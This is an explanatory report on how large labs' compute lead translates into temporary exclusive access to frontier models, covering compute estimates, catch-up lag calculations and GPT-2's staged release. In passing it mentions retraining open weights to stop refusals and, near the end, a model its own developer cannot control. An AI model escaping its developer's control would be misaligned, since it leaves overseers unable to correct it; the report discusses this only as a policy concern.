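# How the compute advantage of large AI labs affects control over access to frontier models

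## The compute gap and what access control means

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, build nearly all of them, and each decides who may use its models. A company can keep a model in-house, share it with partners, sell it as a service or publish it for anyone to copy. Access control, or gating, means limiting who may use a model or what they may use it for. Companies gate their models partly to protect trade secrets and income, and partly to keep dangerous abilities away from people who would misuse them.

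Restricting access to one company's model does not stop someone else from building an equivalent. Most people can't build one because computing power, or compute, is too expensive. Compute is the processing work that AI chips do, counted in operations or in chips and hours. The largest companies have thousands of times more of it than a university or a nonprofit. This gap may let a company keep a withheld model to itself for a long time, but how long depends on which part of the gap one considers, because a rival can match one model without having all the compute the leader has.

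### Training, weights and control

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict how a text continues. The weights start out random. In training, the developer's software feeds the model a batch of text, measures how badly it predicted each next word, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. The software repeats this with new batches many thousands of times. Training compute is the total arithmetic this takes, usually given in floating-point operations (FLOP).

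In principle, anyone can estimate how long training will take by multiplying the operations in one round by the number of rounds and dividing by the speed of the chips. In *$100K or 100 Days*, Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) did this for several small published models and checked the results on real hardware. For the Pythia family of language models, the calculated time was too low by a factor of six, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. The original developers had trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, in three days on 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the usual AI chip). Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few rounds on four Nvidia A100 chips and estimated that the full training would take 41 days with default settings and 18 days after careful tuning. The version with 6.9 billion weights, still tiny by the standards of the large AI companies,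 would take 170 days on the same four chips even after tuning.

Training a model produces a file containing its weights. The file may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make, but copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy and enough chips to load it can run the model. Control over access therefore depends on control over the weights.

A company that keeps the weights on servers it controls handles every request itself, so it can refuse requests, log them, cut off customers, and change or withdraw the model. It gives up all of this if it publishes the weights, because people can then run the model on their own machines, where the company can't see how they use it. They can also train it further, for instance to stop it refusing certain requests. The company can take down the download page, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

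### Degrees of access

A developer can choose among several levels of access between secrecy and full publication. The most closed is internal use, where only the developer's staff run the model and outsiders may not know it exists.

The next level of access is a trusted access programme, in which the developer gives vetted partners a model, or functions of it, that the public cannot use. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) discusses a wider idea, structured access, in which the developer allows controlled interaction with a model and limits how people can use, modify or reproduce it. Its examples are two early language models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B, which both had programmes for researchers in universities, government and civil society. The paper also notes that nobody had settled who qualifies for such programmes, how much a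 researcher may probe a model, or who watches for misuse. If a partner receives the model's weights, the developer can rely only on a contract to control how they are used.

Most people use these models through a public service, where anyone with an account can send requests through an app or a programming interface. The company still holds the weights and can still filter and monitor traffic, but two things weaken its control. Cloud firms such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft also host OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers, on machines that the developer may not run. Users can also collect a model's answers and train another model on them, a practice called distillation.

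Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, whether or not the developer also publishes the data and code. Meta's Llama models are the best-known example. They were also the models researchers used most in the large sample of papers that Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and recipe, so others can study how it was made and, with enough compute, rebuild it. Pythia is fully open, which is why Khandelwal and colleagues could work out what it would take to train it again.

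A developer can move step by step towards openness and stop at any point. It can also move back as long as the weights have stayed on machines under its control, but not after it publishes them. This gives a cautious developer some reason to start closed, whatever it plans to do later.

### What the chips are for

An AI company uses compute for experiments, final training runs and serving users. Experiments include testing ideas in small runs before committing a large budget to them, generating artificial training data, and training models that the company never releases. The final training run produces the released model. Serving users, or inference, means running the finished model to answer requests.

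The final run attracts most of the attention and takes surprisingly little of the money. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies for Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI development. For OpenAI they used an earlier Epoch estimate for 2024. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. To price the final runs, Denain and Wu took the estimated operations behind each released model and converted them into dollars:

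cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. They assumed it was 15 to 35% for the main phase of training. The price was $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
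| MiniMax (late 2024 to autumn 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

These are shares of spending, not operations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-prepared final run does, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of operations.

By a rough estimate from the same figures, the gap is smaller for final runs alone. OpenAI spent about 35 times as much as MiniMax on all research compute, but only about 15 times as much on final runs. Against Z.ai, the ratio falls from about 23 to about 18. The narrowing for MiniMax is due in good part to its Hailuo video models. If final runs exclude all of these models, the share of MiniMax's research compute that went to final runs drops to about 12%, and OpenAI's spending on final runs is about 28 times MiniMax's. The error bars are wide and the periods do not quite match,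 so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact ratios.

Serving users further widens the gap between a lab's total compute and the compute used for a single training run. OpenAI reportedly paid $6.8 billion for cloud computing in 2024 (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 2026). If about $500 million of that went to final training runs, those runs accounted for about 7% of its compute spending, across all the models it released in that period. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between research and serving around a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

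The gap in total compute can be much larger than the gap that matters for copying one model. A follower needs to match only one of the leader's several training runs. It can also run fewer experiments if it learns from publications, rumours or the leader's own product which ideas work, or just that something is possible. It doesn't need to serve a billion people either, and if it publishes its weights, users can run the model on their own chips.

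How much followers save on experiments is less clear. If they could skip most of the exploration, a larger share of their research spending should go to final training runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai hardly does, and Denain and Wu call three data points inconclusive. A follower also needs enough connected chips in one place for the whole run, which rules out most university groups, even well-informed ones. The leader's larger total compute is still a considerable advantage because it makes possible the experiments behind the next model.

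Even at a rich company, total compute overstates what any one project can get. Andrew Dai, a researcher at Google's AI lab, left after concluding that he would never get enough compute there to improve how models understand images. *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports his case and colleagues' complaints that paying cloud customers and the flagship Gemini model come first. "Inside Google, every TPU has three suitors," the AI researcher Oren Etzioni told the newspaper, referring to Google's own AI chip.

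### The size of the gap

Epoch AI compares fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Its estimates from September 2026 cover the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025, whether owned or rented.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
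| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The OpenAI figure is the best supported. OpenAI disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that the company's chips resemble the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, allows for a delay before new chips go live, and divides the power by what each type of chip draws. A second estimate, based on OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion in 2025, is close, at 1.64 million. The main evidence for Anthropic is a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors, and OpenAI is not a neutral source on a competitor. The memo puts Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters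 of OpenAI's, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between frontier AI, advertising systems and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

These figures are also nearly a year old, and the industry changes quickly. OpenAI's fleet grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times its 2025 spending. If OpenAI spends as planned, it will have several times as many chips as the table shows.

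*Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists some of the largest purchases American universities had announced: 384 H100s at Harvard in 2023, then 600 at the University of Texas at Austin and 300 at Princeton in 2024. It puts the companies' advantage at more than 1,000 times. Epoch's figures support this. OpenAI ended 2024 with about 386,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 640 times the Austin purchase, 1,000 times Harvard's and 1,300 times Princeton's. By the end of 2025, the ratios to the same purchases would be about 2,900, 4,500 and 5,800. Pooling narrows the gap considerably. Khandelwal and colleagues mention a Swiss plan for 10,000 H100s to serve all the country's universities, and OpenAI had about 175 times that much compute at the end of 2025.

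### What a single researcher can use

Few academics have a whole university cluster to themselves. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Better-equipped respondents could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for a few days. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting from a cloud provider. On 41% of respondents' clusters, a single job could not run across several machines, which limits the size of model that researchers there can train. The sample is small, and the team recruited it by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack. The Stanford brief gives a similar range of one to eight GPUs.

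Hao and colleagues have since asked 229 first authors what hardware they used for their papers on foundation models (large models that others adapt to many tasks). Most projects used between one and eight GPUs, and one to four was the most common answer every year. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs but a mean of 46, because a few projects used far more than the rest. This survey is newer and larger, but it asked how many GPUs finished projects used rather than how many the researchers could have had. The two can differ because researchers choose projects that fit their hardware, and a survey of papers misses the ideas they dropped for lack of GPUs.

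Academic compute shows signs of slow growth. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of language-processing papers, shows single-GPU work declining and set-ups of 3 to 16 GPUs becoming more common, while papers that report more than 32 remain rare. Yet *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) still cites the 2024 survey's figure of about four GPUs. Mint's *India's universities face GPU crunch as AI research drives demand* reports that Cochin University of Science and Technology has 24 A100s and rents time on them to other institutions. OpenAI's fleet may have grown about seventeenfold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and none of the academic figures show growth close to that.

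Whether more chips would change what academics achieve is a separate question. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked American AI researchers about the obstacles they face, and the answers reported in *Resource Democratization* go against the popular view that compute is the main barrier. But the question was about research in general, much of which doesn't need a large model, whereas four GPUs are too few to train an equivalent of a frontier model.

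### The academic retreat from large models

University groups once built most of the large models. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the change using a dataset of about 650 notable machine learning models, which had advanced the state of the art, drawn many citations or had clear historical importance. They left out models that were notable only for wide use, because companies already have customers and would have dominated that category from the start. They counted a model as large if its training compute was in the top quarter among models of its own period. A fixed cut-off would have classed every early model as small and every recent one as large.

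On that count, academic labs produced around 65% of large models in the early 2010s and around 10% in the first years of the 2020s. Industry-only teams produced about 81% in 2022. The imbalance was greater among language and image-generating models. Of the 23 with more than a billion weights released in 2022, companies alone built 16 and universities alone built one. Allen and Taufer give a broader count for 2024 that includes notable models of any size. Industry produced nearly 90% of those, and Epoch AI found none from academia.

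Besiroglu and colleagues worry mostly that the compute gap will weaken outside scrutiny. Companies have reasons to withhold their work, including protecting intellectual property and avoiding misuse that would damage their reputation. In a sample of papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, all-academic teams released the code of their new models about 81% of the time. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate a rate of about 49% for all-industry teams. People who cannot obtain a model can hardly test it. Companies do test their own products, but the researchers doubt that their incentive to do so is strong enough, since customers and regulators understand the risks poorly and being first to market is profitable. Academics can publish awkward findings at less personal risk. As an example of the risk in industry, the researchers cite a critique of large language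 models that reportedly led to one of its authors losing her job at Google.

Outside researchers can probably scrutinize a model without the means to train one, provided they have a copy. Besiroglu and colleagues give some evidence for this. After Google released its language model BERT in 2018, it became the subject of many academic papers, including 65 at NeurIPS in 2021 alone. But this kind of scrutiny depends on companies continuing to publish models that resemble the ones they sell. If they don't, an outside researcher with four GPUs needs the company's permission to study its models. Besiroglu and colleagues therefore recommend publicly funded compute, structured access for researchers and independent audits.

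### Compute outside the leading labs

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the five best-resourced developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then. If a chip takes three months to go from sale to operation, about 16 million were running. The median estimates for the five developers in a later Epoch table add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of that. If the delay is six months, only 12 million were running and the share is about half, so "less than half" is likely but not certain.

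Epoch's list of probable users of the remaining compute includes smaller language-model companies, firms that run open-weight models, recommendation systems such as Instagram's, and work on images, biology and robotics. Much of this compute can still be rented. At the prices that Denain and Wu assume, a thousand H100-class chips would cost between $1.1 million and $2.2 million for thirty days. That is more chips than the University of Texas bought, at a price that a mid-sized company or government agency could afford but a doctoral student could not. For a lab that wants to keep a capability to itself, the concern is therefore people with money and some expertise but no frontier model of their own. Matching the capability gets easier for them over time because the cost of training a model of any given performance tends to fall (the access effect), although the leader's own budget also buys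 more each year (the performance effect).

The spare capacity may not last. When Epoch wrote in May 2026, prices per GPU-hour had risen about 30% that year, and Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of a second site for up to $15 billion a year. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% in five. Epoch calls this naive and doubts that such growth can continue without an economic transformation.

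## How a lead in compute becomes a period of exclusive access

The cost of training a model to a given standard can fall very fast. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a common test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 but only $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) presents a simple framework for working out who gains from such price falls, and in what order. The framework explains why a large budget can give a company exclusive access to a new capability, and why that exclusivity is temporary.

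### From money to performance

Suppose a developer spends *i* dollars on compute for a training run. The price of hardware determines how many operations, *b*, the money buys. The quality of the training methods determines what performance, *p*, those operations produce:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h is hardware price-performance and f_a is algorithmic efficiency. Each year, chips deliver more operations per dollar and methods get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed sum of money buys better performance.

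On a graph of performance against investment, this improvement shifts the whole curve up and to the left. The leftward shift is the access effect and the upward shift is the performance effect. Because both come from the same movement, an improvement that makes last year's best model cheaper to copy usually also lets this year's largest budget buy more performance.

Pilz and colleagues use "performance" to mean something a developer can measure directly, such as how accurately a model predicts the next word, and "capability" to mean something the model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. Performance rises smoothly with compute, but a capability may appear rather suddenly, so they treat each capability as a threshold on the performance scale.

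### Three actors and one capability

Pilz and colleagues then trace the progress of three kinds of actor towards an unspecified "Capability X". The large compute investor spends heavily to advance the frontier. The secondary actor, such as a mid-sized company, also spends a good deal but does not try to lead. The compute-limited actor is an individual, an academic group or a small collaboration.

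At first, the large investor, the secondary actor and the individual are all unable to train a model with Capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor becomes able to train one, and for a while nobody else can. If it keeps the weights to itself, it alone decides who may use the capability. Later the secondary actor can train one too, without having raised its budget, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has models far better than the one that first had Capability X.

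Large investors will probably also be the first to encounter most dangerous capabilities, such as exploiting flaws in software or helping to design biological weapons. These capabilities then spread to actors who are more numerous and harder to oversee. Pilz and colleagues add, however, that a developer may not immediately notice what its own model can do, and that some specialised models with dangerous uses need so little compute that a large budget does not guarantee developing them first.

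*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes a possible end point of the process, at which a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments could then no longer prevent such training by controlling compute.

### How long the lag lasts

Pilz and colleagues draw their curves without numbers, so they do not say how long each actor has to wait. Their framework, with a few extra assumptions, gives a rough formula for that wait. The formula and the worked examples here are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

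Say that the leader spends G times the follower's present budget on the first model with Capability X. The cost of reaching X then falls by a factor r every year, while the follower's budget grows by a factor s. After t years, the cost has fallen to G/r^t times the follower's original budget, and the follower has s^t times that budget to spend. The two are equal when (r × s)^t = G, which gives

t = ln G / ln(r × s)

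| Leader's spending relative to follower's budget | Lag with r = 4 and a constant budget (s = 1) | Lag with r = 4 and a budget that doubles yearly (s = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 months | 13 months |
| 1,000 times | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |

Because the lag grows with the logarithm of the gap, a gap a hundred times larger gives a lag only three times as long. This makes it hard for a company to turn a huge compute advantage into lasting control. It also means a rough figure for G is good enough for most purposes.

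The lag also depends on the size of the compute gap. OpenAI spent perhaps 15 to 28 times as much as MiniMax on final training runs. If the ratio was the same for a single model, the lag would be between 2.0 and 2.4 years at r = 4 with a constant budget. A university group facing a thousandfold gap would need five years. But it may not have to wait that long, because exclusive access ends when the first follower matches the capability. If that follower publishes its weights, everyone further behind gets the capability without training anything.

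### How fast training gets cheaper

The least certain number in the formula is r, which combines cheaper hardware with better methods. The hardware part is easier to measure. Rahman (2024) found that performance per dollar improves around 30% each year. A newer estimate from Epoch AI, which weights each chip by how much buyers spent on it, puts the improvement at 49% a year between 2023 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. Almost all of that improvement came after mid-2024, when Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate the market. These figures apply to buyers, and a follower who rents may gain nothing from better chips for a time, since rental prices rose in early 2026.

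Estimates of how fast methods improve vary far more. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and his co-authors fitted statistical models to published results and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of roughly 3 a year. Across their ten best-fitting models, the 95% interval for the halving time ran from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The study covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a mass of text, and not later phases such as training a model to reason step by step. Multiplying 3 for methods by 1.3 for hardware gives 3.9, so r = 4 is a reasonable reading of this older evidence.

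Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capabilities more broadly. Most tests become too easy within a couple of years, which makes long trends hard to see. The researchers therefore combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale, C, and assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation shared a training recipe and differed in compute. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To keep C constant while b rises by that much, ln F must fall by 0.297/0.168, or about 1.77, which means that the compute requirement falls about sixfold a year.

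The estimate of k is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. The Llama 2 generation alone implies a fourfold annual fall, while Llama 3.1 implies a twentyfold one, and the researchers could not explain the difference. Their full range for k is 1 to 50.

Access control depends on how much less compute a later developer needs to reach a capability level that someone else has already reached, which neither study quite measures. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, calls this catch-up progress and estimates it in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of a series of capability levels, he identified the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and fitted a trend line to those records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year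 on the median trend line, and about 60-fold a year on an average that gave more weight to the better-supported levels. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know that the goal is attainable and can train on the output of existing models.

The method is noisy, with estimates for individual capability levels ranging from a twofold to a 30,000-fold annual fall in the compute needed. In the comments on the full version, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a critic argued that two notoriously inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, had produced the result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the point.

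Other objections are harder to dismiss. Newer models may owe some of their scores to closer tuning to the tests, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Even so, Scher and the critic gave similar forecasts when asked, in effect, to bet on the year to September 2026. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall in the compute needed to reach a particular high score, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold. Scher's overall estimate for catch-up progress is 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

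The falling cost of running models suggests that methods are improving more slowly. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that better methods cut the price of running open-weight models by a factor of 3.2 a year. Scher accepts that such trends count somewhat against his higher figures, although running a model differs from training one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay that reviews most of this literature, estimates that training efficiency improves by a factor of about 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. The essay describes the evidence as shoddy.

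The following table shows how much the choice of estimate matters. Each row multiplies one estimate for methods by Epoch's estimate of 1.49 for hardware and keeps the follower's budget constant.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the estimate | Lag for a 10-fold gap | Lag for a 1,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 time (no progress) | Low end of Ho and colleagues | 5.8 years | 17 years |
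| 3 times | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 18 months | 4.6 years |
| 6 times | Central estimate of Ho and colleagues | 13 months | 3.2 years |
| 10 times | Epoch AI | 10 months | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 9 months | 2.2 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 6 months | 1.5 years |

The first row seems to overstate how long followers take to catch up, given how quickly small models have improved since 2023. Without it, the estimates for a thousandfold gap in compute range from about a year and a half to four and a half years. A company deciding whether to withhold a model would probably be better off planning for the shorter end, because the catch-up estimates describe its situation.

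### Whether small developers gain as much

All of these calculations assume that r is the same for everybody. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that assumption. The 3-fold annual estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period and could account for less than a tenfold gain. When they added figures from other papers for innovations they had not tested, the total was still below a hundredfold.

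The proposed explanation is that the most important innovation, the Transformer, helps large developers more. In the late 2010s, the field moved from LSTMs, older networks that read text one step at a time, to Transformers, which nearly all language models now use. In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets gives an advantage in the hundreds. On this account, small developers have not gained much more from better algorithms than from better hardware.

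Gundlach and colleagues point out that the same series of models can show 63% annual progress when measured against an LSTM and none when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Today's followers and leaders both already use Transformers, so much of the historical progress won't help followers close the gap, and r could be well below 3 unless new ideas arrive.

But the experiments used less than 10^18 operations, and the conclusions concern models trained with more than ten thousand times as much. The experiments also leave out most of the improvement in training data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, September 2026) separated the effect of changes in model design between 2019 and 2025 from that of changes in data, and found that data contributed most of the gain. Patel and Han still call it naive to conclude that the work on models hardly mattered. If they are right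 about data, followers are in a better position than the Transformer results suggest, because some of the best text collections are free to download. Distillation can save followers even more compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

### Budgets, secrets and copied weights

Pilz and colleagues first assume that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that nobody can use a model they did not train. They then relax each assumption, since none holds in practice.

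Leaders' budgets have grown quickly. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that investment in AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year over the past decade. This growth raises the price of the next capability but doesn't slow a follower's approach to one that already exists. If a leader's training budget grows 2.5-fold a year, the follower's stays constant and r is 4, the follower's lag on new generations grows by about eight months a year. If the follower doubles its budget every year, the lag grows by only about five weeks a year.

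Secrecy gives leaders another advantage. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training methods in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 four years later. Pilz and colleagues observe that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies, when information leaks, or when someone else has the same idea. If a leader's private methods are twice as efficient as the published ones, the effect is the same as doubling G, which adds six months to the lag at r = 4. Secrecy would matter much more if it permanently slowed the followers' progress. If r fell from 4 to 2, every lag would double, and a thousandfold gap would last ten years.

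If the leader publishes its model's weights, or if a competitor, a foreign state or a terrorist group steals them, the lag falls to almost nothing, whatever the values of G and r. Exclusive access therefore depends as much on keeping the weights secure as on the compute gap, and the formula is almost irrelevant for a company with poor security.

Near a performance ceiling, the leader has little left to gain from better chips or methods, while followers continue to improve until they catch up. For example, programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and extra compute no longer makes them noticeably more useful. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice assistant that only needs to understand twenty commands and gains nothing from learning rare words. Followers reach Capability X no sooner than they would without the ceiling, but when they do, the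 leader no longer has anything much better.

### AI-assisted research

A developer can also use a model it withholds from everyone else to improve its next one. Pilz and colleagues suggest in a footnote that if models become good enough at research on chips or algorithms, large investors could run many of them as automated workers and pull further ahead. Restricting access to such a model would then add to the compute gap, because competitors couldn't use it for their own research.

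How far this could go depends on the returns to research. Epoch AI describes the usual test, which is whether doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of training. If it does, AI systems that do research could speed up their own improvement without more compute. If it less than doubles efficiency, the process slows down. Published estimates fall both above and below this threshold.

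The essay argues that these estimates need two corrections with opposite effects. They assume that methods improve only about threefold a year, and a higher figure would make runaway progress more likely. They also attribute gains to research effort that may have come from training larger models. Many ideas work in small tests but fail in large ones, so even a great number of automated researchers might spend much of their time waiting for big experiments. The author thinks compute will probably prevent an explosive acceleration, but still gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold efficiency gain within a year.

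Automated research benefits the leading labs whether or not it needs many large experiments. If it needs few, the advantage goes to whoever has the best model and the chips to run many copies of it. If it needs many, the advantage goes to whoever can afford them, mostly the same few companies. Followers share in the gains only when the improved methods leak, or when the leader sells access to a better model that they can distil or use for their own research.

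### What a delay is worth

Withholding a model only delays the spread of a dangerous capability, and if nothing else changes in the meantime, the harm still occurs. Pilz and colleagues therefore stress the importance of the period between when a leader discovers a capability and when people who would misuse it gain access, because others can use that time to prepare.

Defenders have less time to prepare than the lag in the formula, because the lag begins when the leader has trained its model and defenders can't start until they learn what it can do. With a tenfold gap and r = 4, the lag is 20 months. If the company takes six months to discover the capability and another six to tell anyone, defenders have eight months left. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers to test large models thoroughly and share the results with governments. Defenders outside the company also can't benefit from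 a model that is only used inside it, which is an argument for giving some of them early access.

How much defenders can achieve during the period of exclusive access depends on whether the capability favours attack or defence. Their prospects are better in software, where a program's owner can use the leading model to find and repair flaws before weaker models can find them. Once users have installed a repair, later attackers cannot exploit that flaw. The leader's continuing advantage also helps, since defenders can keep using better models than most attackers have.

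A lead in AI may give much less protection in biology, because even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. In that case, the delay before others catch up is useful mainly for building other defences, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment. If those defences take longer to put in place than the delay lasts, withholding the model only postpones the risk.

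The attacker's resources also matter. An individual may be many years behind the leader, but an authoritarian state or a careless company could be close behind, and its model might be nearly as good as the defenders'. Near a performance ceiling, the difference may disappear, although a leader with more chips can still run more copies. Defenders also face legal and commercial obstacles. Automated defence may require access to sensitive networks, and protecting people from manipulation could mean reading their private messages. Companies may see no profit in building such tools, so governments would have to pay for them.

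The hardest case is a model that its own developer cannot control, because nobody could safely use it for defence. The leading companies might agree to stop training such models, but this would work only while few others can build them, and the access effect lets more developers do so every year. Pilz and colleagues think a long pause could require global coordination and strict oversight of compute, and they doubt that even these measures would give full control.

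## GPT-2 and GPT-3: withheld language models and the groups that rebuilt them

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but declined to publish it, to give others time to prepare. AI researchers usually shared their trained models at the time, and the decision caused a long argument. Two master's students published a copy about six months later. OpenAI offered the next model, GPT-3, only as a service from 2020, and outsiders could not get an equivalent for about two years. This time the copies came from a large company and from a collaboration that the French state supplied with computing time.

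### The announcement of GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening passage for a page or more in fairly coherent English. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, and spam and phishing messages, all produced automatically. OpenAI therefore withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset, and published a technical paper and a smaller model with 124 million weights.

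The large model was unreliable. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit or *The Lord of the Rings*. It could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Anyone who wanted to use it for propaganda would still have had to read the output and pick the good pieces.

OpenAI did not expect to keep the capability to itself for long, acknowledging that some researchers could reproduce the work and publish the result. It argued that withholding the model would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised to revisit it in six months.

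In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, published a day after OpenAI announced the model, Jeremy Howard (2019) described language researchers' reaction as largely negative. Some said the model was nothing special, and some suspected that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

### Nine months of staged release

In May 2019 OpenAI settled on a plan it called staged release, which meant publishing larger and larger versions of GPT-2 with a pause after each.

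| Date | Weights in the published model | Share of full size |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | 124 million | 8% |
| May 2019 | 355 million | 23% |
| August 2019 | 774 million | 50% |
| November 2019 | 1.5 billion | 100% |

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, says the company paused between releases to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Before each release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of the model, whether anyone was misusing the smaller versions, and how soon others would publish something similar. In May it judged that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. Other groups' progress therefore partly determined the release schedule, since there was little point in withholding a model that others could build.

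OpenAI also gave the larger models to selected partners before publishing them. By August it had four, all universities or university centres. According to OpenAI, Cornell was measuring how far people believe machine-written text, and the University of Texas at Austin was testing whether software can still detect such text after someone has trained the model further. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute was studying how extremists might use the models, and the University of Oregon was studying bias.

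In one test by OpenAI's partners at Cornell, 72% of a group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had selected the best GPT-2 samples. In a later Cornell survey, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, the half-size model 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter model 6.07. OpenAI took the small difference between the two largest models as a reason to release the full model. Its partners at Middlebury showed that they could train GPT-2 further to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism.

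Detection was less encouraging, because OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output and the company thought a system in real use would need at least 99.9% accuracy. If a filter wrongly flagged even 1% of a million genuine posts, it would mislabel 10,000 of them as machine-written. After nine months, researchers had learned a good deal about the risk but had not built a defence that worked.

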